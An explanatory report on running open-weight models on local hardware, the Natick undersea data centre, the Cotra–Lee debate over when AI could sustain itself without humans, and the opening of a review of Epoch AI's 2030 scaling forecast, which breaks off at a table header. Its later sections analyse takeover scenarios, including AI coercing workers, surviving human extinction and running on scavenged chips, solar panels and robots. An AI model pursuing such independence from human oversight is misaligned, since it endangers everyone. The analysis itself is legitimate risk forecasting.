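
Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users don't have to pay the developer for tokens, but they need a machine that can hold the model. In 2026 that machine may be a gaming computer or a rack that costs millions of dollars, depending on the model. The main limit is memory, and the amount a model needs is easy to calculate.

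### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up:

**bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Many developers release their models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation rounds each parameter to a coarser scale so it needs only 8 or 4 bits. Accuracy usually drops only slightly at 4 bits and more below that.

| Model | Parameters | Used for each token | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
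|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2 TB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

The parameter counts come from Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a repackaged copy of Alibaba's model and its documentation, the guide site Local AI Master, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Real 4-bit files take slightly more than half a byte per parameter because they also store scaling factors. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, which gives 14.6 GB for the Qwen model. Local AI Master puts Kimi K2.6 at 520 GB, and the cloud company Thunder Compute puts Kimi K3 at 1.56 TB.

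A running model also needs room for its KV cache, which grows with the text it has read and written:

**cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value that each layer stores. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 keep a growing cache, and the others compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. With 4 heads of 256 numbers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 65,536 bytes per token. It therefore takes 0.5 GB for 8,000 tokens, 8.4 GB for 128,000 and 17 GB for the model's standard maximum of 262,144. At the same precision, Kimi K2.6 uses only slightly more per token, although it is 37 times larger, so cache size depends more on the model's design than on its size.

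Including 2 GB for other software, Qwen3.6-27B needs about 25 GB of memory at a context of 128,000 tokens, roughly the minimum its developer recommends. This fits on a 32 GB graphics card but not a 24 GB one. At the standard maximum context it needs 34 GB, so it fits on the 32 GB card only if the user quantises the cache too.

### Why unused parameters still take up memory

Kimi K2.6 uses only 3% of its parameters for each token because it is a mixture of experts. A small router in each layer selects which experts process the token. In the model's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, the router selects eight of 384 experts, according to the documentation site Lattice. The next token may need a different eight. If the selections were random, a text of 200 tokens would use almost 99% of a layer's experts. Real selections are less even, but the machine can't determine in advance which experts it will need.

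The number of active parameters therefore mostly affects speed, while the total number determines memory. Kimi K2.6 reads only a fifth more parameters per token than Qwen3.6-27B. A user could keep Kimi K2.6's experts on a disk and load them when needed, but its active parameters take up 17 GB at 4 bits, so a fast solid-state disk reading 10 GB per second could take almost two seconds per token.

### A gaming card, a server and a rack

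| | One consumer GPU | One server | One full rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | RTX 5090 | 8 H100s | 72 GB300s |
| Memory | 32 GB | 640 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Price | $3,800 or more | About $320,000 | About $5.8 million |
| Power | 575 W | About 11 kW | About 144 kW |
| Largest of the three models it can hold | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |

The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card. Its price in the table, which excludes the rest of the computer, is a mid-2026 figure from The AI Bench, a site about running AI at home. Epoch AI put the card's price at under $2,500 in August 2025, and it has risen since then, probably in part because of the memory shortage. The server and rack figures are estimates based on the illustrative $40,000 per H100, New Carlisle's power use without cooling, and Colossus 2's cost per accelerator, which includes a share of the site's cost.

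A single modern server could hold Kimi K3, because eight newer accelerators with 288 GB each have 2.3 TB in total. Thunder Compute says that the model needs several servers, which is true of servers with H100s, because the weights alone would fill more than two of them.

Buyers can use the same arithmetic to check other claims. TensorFeed, a hardware guide, says the RTX 5090 can hold a quantised 70-billion-parameter model "with context to spare". At 4 bits, that model's weights take up 35 GB, which is more memory than the card has.

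The AI Bench (2026) also describes an $8,500 computer with two graphics cards that runs a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters. By its estimate, the computer would take about 42 months to pay for itself compared with a $200-a-month Claude subscription. By then the hardware would be old, and the subscription gives access to a stronger model.

### What one machine gives up

The RTX 5090 has to read all 14.6 GB of Qwen3.6-27B's weights to generate each token. TensorFeed gives the card's memory speed as 1,792 GB per second, which allows at most 123 tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of context, the card also has to read the cache, which lowers the limit to 78 tokens per second, and real speeds are below these limits.

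The number of agents that can run in parallel drops much further. Once the weights are loaded, about 15 GB remains for caches, enough for about eight agents with 27,000 tokens each (the average in Artificial Analysis' coding test) but only one with 128,000. By NVIDIA's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 rack could run about 4,100 agents with 27,000 tokens each, while an older server with eight H200s could run only about 11.

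The rack also uses less electricity per agent, about 35 W compared with 72 W for each of the eight agents on the card, because the rack's agents share each reading of the weights. A single agent on the card would use up to 575 W. An owner with one card also has no spare, so if it fails, the agent stops until someone replaces the card.

### Speeds on single-board computers

Some language models run on computers the size of a hand. Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud to Edge*, measured seven small models on four such devices, using 4-bit weights. The table shows their results for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters:

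| Device | Price | Power | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5Stack LLM module | $100 | 1.4 W | 2–3 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | $223 | 11 W | Under 0.4 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI accelerator | $452 | 6 W | 1.5–6 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super | $305 | 12–13 W | 9–11 |

The largest model Renney and colleagues tested had 3 billion parameters and ran at 6.3 tokens per second on the Jetson. None of these devices has enough memory for Qwen3.6-27B. The test was very easy, since each model only had to explain why the sky is blue in up to 100 tokens. They did not measure the quality of the answers or test long contexts or the effects of heat during long runs.

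These speeds are too low for most agent work. GPT-5 needs at least 100,000 tokens for an hour-long software task. Generating that many would take the Jetson about three hours and the plain Raspberry Pi almost four days, even if such a small model could do the task.

Better software might make the Jetson much faster. It can read 102 GB per second from memory, which would allow about 125 tokens per second with a 1.5-billion-parameter model if memory speed were the only limit. The measured speed was less than a tenth of that.

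Small devices don't necessarily save energy either. On the Jetson's GPU, the models used between 1 and 2 joules per token. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre running the much larger Kimi K2.6 would use about 0.7 joules per token with 8,000-token inputs and 2.4 joules with 25,000-token inputs. The boards' advantage is that they can run on a battery and without a network connection.

### How soon frontier scores reach cheap hardware

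In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer GPU lag the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. It fitted a trend line to each group and measured the average gap between the lines. The gap was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score, about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

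The study assumed a context of 8,000 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. A context of 20,000 tokens would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can run from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, according to Epoch AI's own formula. Designs that use less memory for context, such as Qwen3.6-27B, have since removed much of this problem.

Newer scores are consistent with the same range. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April 2025, ten months earlier. However, the Qwen score is for a version hosted online, and a 4-bit copy on a gaming card might do worse.

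The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those that fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher would increase the lag to six months. The leading open-weight models include Kimi K2.6, which needs a server, so the four-month estimate applies to people who can afford one, and the estimate of 6 to 12 months applies to people with a gaming card.

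### Why benchmarks may flatter small models

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. In one example from its data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, just above the 60% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test, Hunyuan scored 52% and Claude 77%, so a buyer who saw only the GPQA result would badly overestimate the small model.

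*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers mostly cannot see. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of the difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside providers to keep questions secret, and the providers' software sometimes lowers scores.

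Tests of hacking skill give intermediate results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models.

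These comparisons cover large open models, and the gap between test scores and real work could be even bigger for small ones. If the lag measured on private tests were also double for small models, an ability that seems to take seven months to appear in models that run on a gaming card would take more than a year.

Results on single questions are also weak evidence of how a model will perform on long tasks. *Intelligence per Watt* reports that the best local model beat or tied with a frontier model 71% of the time in 2025, up from 23% in 2023. Ties on easy questions count towards this rate. At that rate, an agent that had to match the frontier model at each of ten independent steps would succeed about 3% of the time.

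### Where the savings come from

Better training has done the most to expand what cheap hardware can run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much higher rate. A comment on that essay points out that training has become a poorer measure of total cost, because reasoning models also do a lot of computing when people use them. A model that takes little computing to train may still be large, so neither rate shows how fast memory needs are falling.

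Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek then trained it on answers from the much larger R1 model, and in January 2025 the distilled version scored 62% while needing no more memory. Distillation requires a stronger model and access to its answers, so progress could slow if frontier developers stopped improving their models or prevented others from copying the answers.

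Lower precision is closest to its limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for weights by three quarters, but only once, and Moonshot AI already releases Kimi K3 at 4 bits. Going down to 2 bits would halve that memory again but reduce quality more, and no simple rounding scheme can use less than 1 bit per parameter.

Better chips are easing hardware limits slowly. The RTX 5090 has a third more memory than the RTX 4090 it replaced, and Tunguz says GPUs take about 2.7 years to double their efficiency. CraftRigs, another hardware guide, reports that the top gaming card's power draw rose by 28% in one generation. The RTX 5090's price has risen by half, so a dollar buys less of its memory than in 2025.

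*The Price of Progress* attributes falling AI prices to economic forces as well as to hardware and algorithms. Competition between AI companies can lower the price per token, but it doesn't reduce the memory a model needs to run on someone's own machine.

### A fixed ability and a moving frontier

The hardware needed for a fixed level of ability keeps shrinking. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. At 4 bits, the weights would take up almost 1 TB. Google's Gemma 2 came out a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and scored slightly higher than it on both GPQA Diamond and LM Arena. It has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 15 GB at 4 bits.

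Over the same period, the largest models have grown. Kimi K3 needs three times as much memory as Kimi K2.6 and uses more than three times as many parameters for each token. An H100 server that could hold K2.6, Moonshot AI's best model in April 2026, can't hold K3, but it can run better models of K2.6's size as they come out.

A shortage of large machines therefore limits who can run the newest models, but as long as training methods keep improving, it only delays when small machines can run models with the same abilities. Perhaps a year or two after an ability first appears at the frontier, many people will be able to run AI systems with roughly that ability on cheap hardware, beyond the control of the companies that developed them.

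The engineer Ahmad Osman predicts that a new model, smaller than GLM-5.2 but as capable, will run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 itself is too large for the card. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable on hacking tasks to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, so Epoch AI's trend of a 6 to 12 month lag would give an earlier date, between May 2026 and February 2027. Osman's later date allows for some difference between benchmark scores and performance in real work.

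Some developers already find small models useful, though mainly under supervision. One who commented on *How far behind are open models* has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, but sometimes chooses Qwen, the smaller model, for routine programming. Because Qwen needs close supervision, the developer continues to understand the code. That is useful for routine programming, but the need for supervision makes the model unsuitable for an agent that has to run overnight.

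## Running without people: the sealed Natick data centre and the self-sufficiency debate

Large AI systems depend on people who replace broken parts. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft ran a data centre inside a sealed steel tube on the seabed off Scotland, and very few of its servers failed. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary computers can run for years without repairs. An AI that had to run indefinitely would also need new chips, electricity and working robots. Forecasts of when AI could provide these for itself range from less than ten years to never.

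### Two years on the seabed

The idea of an underwater data centre came from Sean James, a Microsoft employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, Microsoft lowered a full-size data centre 36 metres to the seabed off the Orkney Islands in June 2018. Microsoft's *Project Natick* describes the data centre as a tube about the size of a shipping container, which held 864 standard servers in 12 racks and drew 240 kW. The team filled it with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure. The sea cooled the servers, and the Orkney grid supplied the electricity.

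Microsoft designed the tube to run for up to five years without maintenance. If a server failed, the operators left it switched off. They raised the tube on 9 July 2020, after about two years.

Microsoft's website says only that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. The trade publication's article Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives the counts:

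| | Seabed | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failures in just over 25 months | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Average monthly failure rate | 0.03% | 0.24% |

These counts give a ratio of 8.4, which agrees with Microsoft's figure. The nine-server difference between 855 and 864 has no clear explanation, but it hardly affects the result. The small number of failures matters more, because with only 14 in total, the true advantage could be anywhere from less than threefold to almost thirtyfold. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

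### Why so few servers failed

The two main reasons Microsoft suggested were that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that nobody was there to knock components while replacing others. Data Center Dynamics adds that the temperature outside the tube was steady. The team presented its explanations as hypotheses and sent failed servers and cables to Microsoft's headquarters for analysis to test them.

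The experiment can't separate these causes because the tube changed all of them at once. A sealed container of nitrogen on land would help to show how much the sea contributed, and a sealed container of ordinary air would do the same for the nitrogen. The two groups of servers may also have done different work. The land servers stood beside machines that ran Microsoft's cloud service, while more than 18 Microsoft teams used the undersea servers, which later ran calculations for COVID-19 research.

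If technicians cause some failures, a data centre without them should lose machines more slowly than records from staffed sites suggest. Microsoft hoped to use the findings on land, where an operator could seal a room and still reach it without a ship.

### From ordinary servers to accelerators

Natick's servers used about 280 watts each. A server with eight H100s uses about 11 kW, 40 times as much. The whole undersea data centre could not have powered two of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Higher power puts more stress on parts as they heat up and cool down. It also requires liquid cooling close to the chips, with pumps and seals that can fail.

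Many of the faults in Meta's training records, such as defective memory and firmware bugs, have little to do with air or technicians' mistakes. Nitrogen would protect an accelerator's circuit board from corrosion, but it would not repair a weak memory stack. Natick's servers included programmable chips that speed up certain calculations, but these are much simpler than the accelerators that run large models.

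Natick could also tolerate failures because its servers could work independently. Six dead servers out of 855 reduced its capacity by 0.7%. Even if sealing cut the failure rate to an eighth of Meta's, a training job on 100,000 GPUs would still stop three or four times a day. Running agents on existing models would suit a sealed data centre better than training, particularly if each model fits on one server.

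### Why Microsoft stopped

Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data centre operations, told Data Center Dynamics that her team had worked on Natick "and it worked", but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Microsoft said it would still use Natick to research ideas such as cooling servers by immersing them in liquid.

*AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) reports that Microsoft ended Project Natick in 2024 without giving a reason. Other analysts have suggested that environmental permits and the need for faster upgrades contributed. Experts interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* considered it impractical for businesses from the start.

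The upgrade problem has become more serious since 2020. Microsoft planned to replace all the servers about every five years. An operator that sealed in H200s would soon have good reason to replace them with much faster GB300s, even if every chip still worked. Raising Natick took a full day, using robots and winches in unusually calm seas.

### China's undersea data centres

The Chinese company HiCloud has run servers under the sea off the southern island province of Hainan since December 2022. Data Center Dynamics' *China's HiCloud reports commercial underwater data center modules are working* cites the project's manager, who says the servers have fewer faults because the modules contain no dust or oxygen. He gave no failure rates. HiCloud expects the modules to last 25 years, far longer than the servers inside them.

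In June 2025, HiCloud's general manager, Su Yang, went further, claiming in Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025) that the Hainan site had had no server failures and needed no on-site maintenance. Each of the site's modules can hold up to 500 servers, according to MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers*. At Natick's failure rate, a full module should have had about four failures in those 30 months, and the chance of none would be less than 2%. The claim could still be true if the module was partly empty, the servers were better or HiCloud defines a failure differently, but it needs independent confirmation.

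HiCloud's newer site is about 10 km off Shanghai, in the Lingang area. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) reported in February that the first phase was running with a capacity of 2.3 MW. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) reports that the site officially opened in May, with a planned capacity of 24 MW. After cooling and other overhead, 2.3 MW would supply about 1,000 accelerators at 2 kW each.

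The Lingang design also keeps its power equipment within reach of technicians. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) describes a platform above the water for this equipment and a 1,950-ton underwater cabin for the servers, an arrangement that greatly reduces maintenance costs. The site can draw on a wind farm, the onshore grid and diesel generators, so it still depends on power plants and fuel deliveries. Failed servers remain hard to reach, and Kshetri notes that an operator may have to raise a whole undersea module to repair one computer.

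The Chinese sites have shown that undersea data centres can run commercially and need little electricity for cooling. But they add little to Natick's evidence on reliability without published failure counts for both the undersea servers and a comparable group on land.

### How quickly an unrepaired data centre shrinks

If machines fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, the share still working is:

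**share still working = (1 − monthly failure rate)^months**

Huawei's Li and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 2–5% of servers in large AI clusters have a hardware failure each month. The table compares these rates with Natick's:

| Monthly failure rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (Natick, seabed) | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.24% (Natick, land) | 97% | 94% | 87% |
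| 2% | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% |

At a loss rate of 2% a month, half the machines would be gone in just under three years. At 5%, losing half would take 13 or 14 months. After a year, the illustrative gigawatt site would drop from 4.9 million agents to 3.8 million at the lower rate, or 2.6 million at the higher one.

As a rough check, if every hardware fault in Meta's 32,000-GPU job had permanently disabled a server, about 5.4% of the servers would have failed each month. Many servers work again after a restart, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

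The rate of losses would also change over time. It could fall once the worst machines had failed, then rise again as the remaining hardware aged.

Software can make hardware losses less disruptive. Li and colleagues designed a recovery system that can keep a model running even if a failed chip never works again, but it handles only isolated chip failures, not a broken network or the loss of several servers at once.

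### The shared equipment that could fail first

The formula treats server failures as independent, but many servers share pumps, power equipment and network switches. Suppose a building's cooling plant has a 5% chance each month of a fault that only a technician can fix. It then has a 54% chance of still working after a year. If it fails, every accelerator in the building has to shut down, even those in perfect condition. Spare pumps reduce the risk until they fail too.

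Electricity would probably be the most urgent problem. A site with its own gas turbines needs a pipeline, and the pipeline needs working compressors. Diesel generators typically have enough fuel on site for a few days at most. A grid connection depends on power stations and on crews who repair damaged lines. After a fault like those in Virginia, some data centres also need staff to reconnect them by hand.

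Natick still had most of these dependencies. Its servers ran unattended, but people on Orkney kept the grid working throughout the experiment. A site with servers as reliable as Natick's could therefore still shut down within days if everyone outside it stopped working.

### What technicians and robots do

Technicians do most of the physical work in a data centre. They replace servers, power supplies, memory and cables, clean optical connectors, change air filters, test and top up coolant, and look for leaks. Electricians and mechanics maintain the batteries, pumps, transformers and generators. When the cause of a fault is unclear, a technician may have to swap parts one at a time until the fault disappears.

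Robots in data centres have mostly done simple, predictable jobs. Robotic arms have fetched tapes from storage libraries for decades, and some operators use mobile robots with cameras and other sensors to patrol their buildings. Walsh said that Microsoft was interested in robots mainly because some new servers would be very heavy, and that the company still needed people. A robot that carries a server to a rack removes a hard part of the job, but someone still has to connect the power, network and coolant.

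Repairs are easier to automate if engineers design the data centre for them. Equipment could have large handles, connectors that engage when a server slides into place and enough space for a robotic arm. Natick suggests another option, which is to install spare servers and never repair anything. At the seabed failure rate, a site would need less than 2% extra capacity to cover five years of losses. If 2% of servers failed each month, it would have to start with more than three times as many as it planned to have running at the end.

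Either approach could remove most technicians from a data centre, but the site would still need people to make its replacement servers and robots.

### Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI

In her January 2026 essay *Self-sufficient AI*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a much stricter test of independence. She argued that debates about whether AI has already reached human-level general intelligence are unproductive, and suggested asking instead when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She considered this plausible within 5 to 10 years.

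The definition covers everything the AI systems need. If a plague killed everyone, the systems would have to repair their own machines and keep the power plants running. To grow, they would also have to mine raw materials, make silicon, turn it into chips and build more robots.

Even keeping a population of a million servers the same size would take a lot of industry. At the 2–5% failure rate, it would need 240,000 to 600,000 repairs or replacements a year. Repairs could cover many of these, but spare parts would run out unless something made more.

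Cotra thinks the test matters because an AI that drove humanity extinct would have to be self-sufficient to survive. She expects easier milestones to be more useful for policy, such as how many people an AI population needs and whether they must be experts.

### Two very different forecasts

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's timeline is far too short. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gave these forecasts:

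| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | "Pretty unlikely" |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

Lee bases his view partly on past robots. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and low profits held it back. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations ten years ago, but Waymo then needed years to deal with the rest.

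These examples show that a working prototype can take a long time to spread. They are less useful for predicting the pace if AI does most of the engineering, which is part of what Cotra expects.

### Robot hands and robot brains

Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more capable.

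Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can control its force precisely. He argues that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it is hard. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what human hands feel, so they can't collect the right training data. She also mentioned the common reply that robots could use other sensors instead, much as driverless cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

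Cotra says she would like to know more about robotic hands, and suggests asking whether anyone could build an excellent one for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows, but if not, better AI might not be enough to solve the problem.

Robots' poor hands may not matter much in a new data centre, where engineers can design the equipment to suit them. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs. But a self-sufficient AI would also have to maintain or replace old mines, power lines and factories that engineers designed for people.

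### The cost of repairing the robots

Lee's objection about repairs is harder to answer with better AI alone. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs $1 million, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days.

A robot population can maintain itself only if repairing a robot takes less work than the robot does between breakdowns. If a robot works for 100 hours before it fails and the repair takes 10 hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts, a tenth of the robots' work goes on repairs. If the repair takes 100 hours, the robots have no time left to maintain power plants or make chips. Better AI could overcome this limit by designing more durable robots or speeding up repairs, but a large number of unreliable robots would not be enough.

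Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. That estimate is not especially pessimistic. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 13 or 14, and a billion after almost 17.

The two forecasts therefore differ mainly on when this growth can start and how many robots it has to produce. Cotra's timeline could work if today's robots are already good enough to start the trend and about 10 million would be sufficient. Lee doesn't think the necessary prototype exists yet, and every year without one pushes back his estimated date.

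### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind their machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from producing faults, is learned from experience and hard to write down.

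Cotra replies that AI companies could train their systems on these tasks before anyone disappeared, because automating them would be profitable. Cotra also argues that more intelligent systems could learn unfamiliar jobs by reading textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error.

The case for profit is strong in chip factories because the 2026 shortage made extra accelerators very valuable. Collier pointed out that attempts to build factories in the United States had run into a lack of trained workers. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but doubts that replacing the workers in existing factories would speed up production much. He suspects that most routine tasks are already automated, which would leave people with the unusual problems that are hardest to automate.

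The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. A chip factory needs chemicals, gases and replacement parts from many suppliers, and automating a small supplier may not be worth the cost. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

A lack of tacit knowledge would therefore be a severe problem for an AI that suddenly lost human help. It is a weaker reason to expect that AI will never become self-sufficient, because systems that work beside experts for years can record what the experts do and practise it.

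### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee agrees, but neither has calculated the number, and it depends heavily on which jobs count. Chip engineers and power station workers clearly count. A broader count would also include miners, lorry drivers and the farmers who feed them. Cotra wants someone to map the whole system and track how the number changes.

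She thinks threat assessment depends heavily on whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. An AI could coerce a few hundred or a few thousand people, or they could choose to help it. Reducing the number of people needed from, for example, 30 million to 1,000 would require automating 99.997% of the work while maintaining the same output. Automating 99% would still leave 300,000 people.

Lee expects progress to stall in that last 1%. A machine fixed to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid robot, so a company may automate nearly all of a job and pay a person to carry parts or repair the machine. The remaining tasks are also scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be there.

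Lee and Cotra both think AI could direct people long before it can replace them. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thinks it would still take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra asked whether a few thousand workers might be enough alongside millions of robots, and Lee said no.

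Cotra and Lee mostly agree that the things to watch over the next few years are the quality of robot hands and the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Cotra would also count specialised machines that take over tasks in chip factories or power stations. Lee considers this weaker evidence, because such machines can become widespread while people still do the essential final tasks.

### How fast robots could build more robots

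Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages of growth that might follow once AI can automate human labour. In the first, AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that better instructions could double each worker's output, better organisation could then triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, but this stage would still depend entirely on people.

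In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more factories. Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year at first. The most recent doubling took six years. At that pace, going from 10,000 robots to 10 million would take about 60 years, compared with about ten if the number doubled every year.

Forethought calculates the one-year figure in two ways. The first starts with US manufacturers' output in 2022, which, minus the cost of materials, was worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If manufacturers spent all of that on more buildings and machines, they could double what they have in about two years, and Forethought expects AI to shorten this to a year or less. The second method compares the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000, with the value of its work. A robot that did six times as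 much as a $40,000-a-year worker would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories and cheaper AI labour raises the estimate to about a year.

Both calculations measure growth in money, which can hide shortages of particular parts. A factory that makes $1 billion worth of cars can't turn them into turbines or memory chips. Buyers already wait years for large gas turbines and new memory factories. Unless AI found substitutes or built these much faster, whichever took longest to build would limit growth in everything that depends on it. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

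The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build other machines. Forethought uses fruit flies and rats, whose populations can double in days or weeks, to suggest how fast such machines might eventually multiply. Cotra thinks very advanced AI might skip ordinary robots and develop small, partly biological machines. Lee accepts that this may be possible but thinks it could take decades. The animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but nobody has built a comparable machine that can run an industry.

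### What an AI could do if everyone died

The research organisation AI Impacts argues that if a powerful AI killed everyone at once today, as some writers on AI risk imagine, it would probably destroy itself too. The grid would fail without workers and spare parts, and accelerators would need replacing after about 5 to 7 years. Much of the knowledge needed to make new ones would have died with the engineers. Even robots with perfect hands would not solve these problems, because skilled work also takes practice.

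One reply starts with a much smaller system, in which an AI as capable as a brilliant human scientist runs on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could build more robots from scrap and collect chips and panels that people had left behind, and each new set could run another copy of the AI. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but a skilled electrician could rewire one with a few car batteries.

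The power requirement is modest. A 400-watt panel might average 80 watts over a year, so an RTX 5090 graphics card at full power would need about seven panels plus batteries. A server with eight H100s would need about 140 panels, and a GB300 rack about 1,800. Spare chips would not run out quickly. If 1,000 accelerators lasted five years each, the system would use up 200 a year, and a stock of 20,000 scavenged accelerators could last a century if they survived storage.

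The reply therefore answers the argument about the grid quite well, at least for a small system. Its weakest assumption is that the AI would be capable enough, since the models that fit on a graphics card in 2026 still need supervision for routine programming, and rebuilding robots from scrap is much harder. Lee's point about repairs also applies, because two robots that break down every few days might not last long enough to build a third. Scavenging also limits growth to the chips that people have already made, so the AI would have to make its own to grow further.

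AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would want to test such skills before risking its survival, and that people would notice if it started running chip factories or a power grid. The AI could instead try to persuade or force experts to help, but AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to win over all the necessary people in so many countries. A reader objected in a comment that the article overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems.

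The argument about detection is strongest if the AI has to practise in secret. Cotra expects companies to automate chip factories and power stations because it is profitable, in which case AI systems would gain the same experience openly, with their owners' help.

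## A forecast checked: Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the limits to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. The size of a run is measured by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI concluded that this growth could probably continue to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4. By late 2026, companies had built enough to test many of the assumptions behind that estimate.

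### Four limits on one run

Epoch AI assessed power, chips, data and communication delay separately. For power and chips, it projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one company could use, and worked out the largest training run possible in two to nine months. The tightest of the four limits sets the size of the run. Many inputs were uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range and linked some of them so that, for example, fast growth in chip production usually came with fast growth in power.

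| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, 80% range (FLOP) | Middle estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
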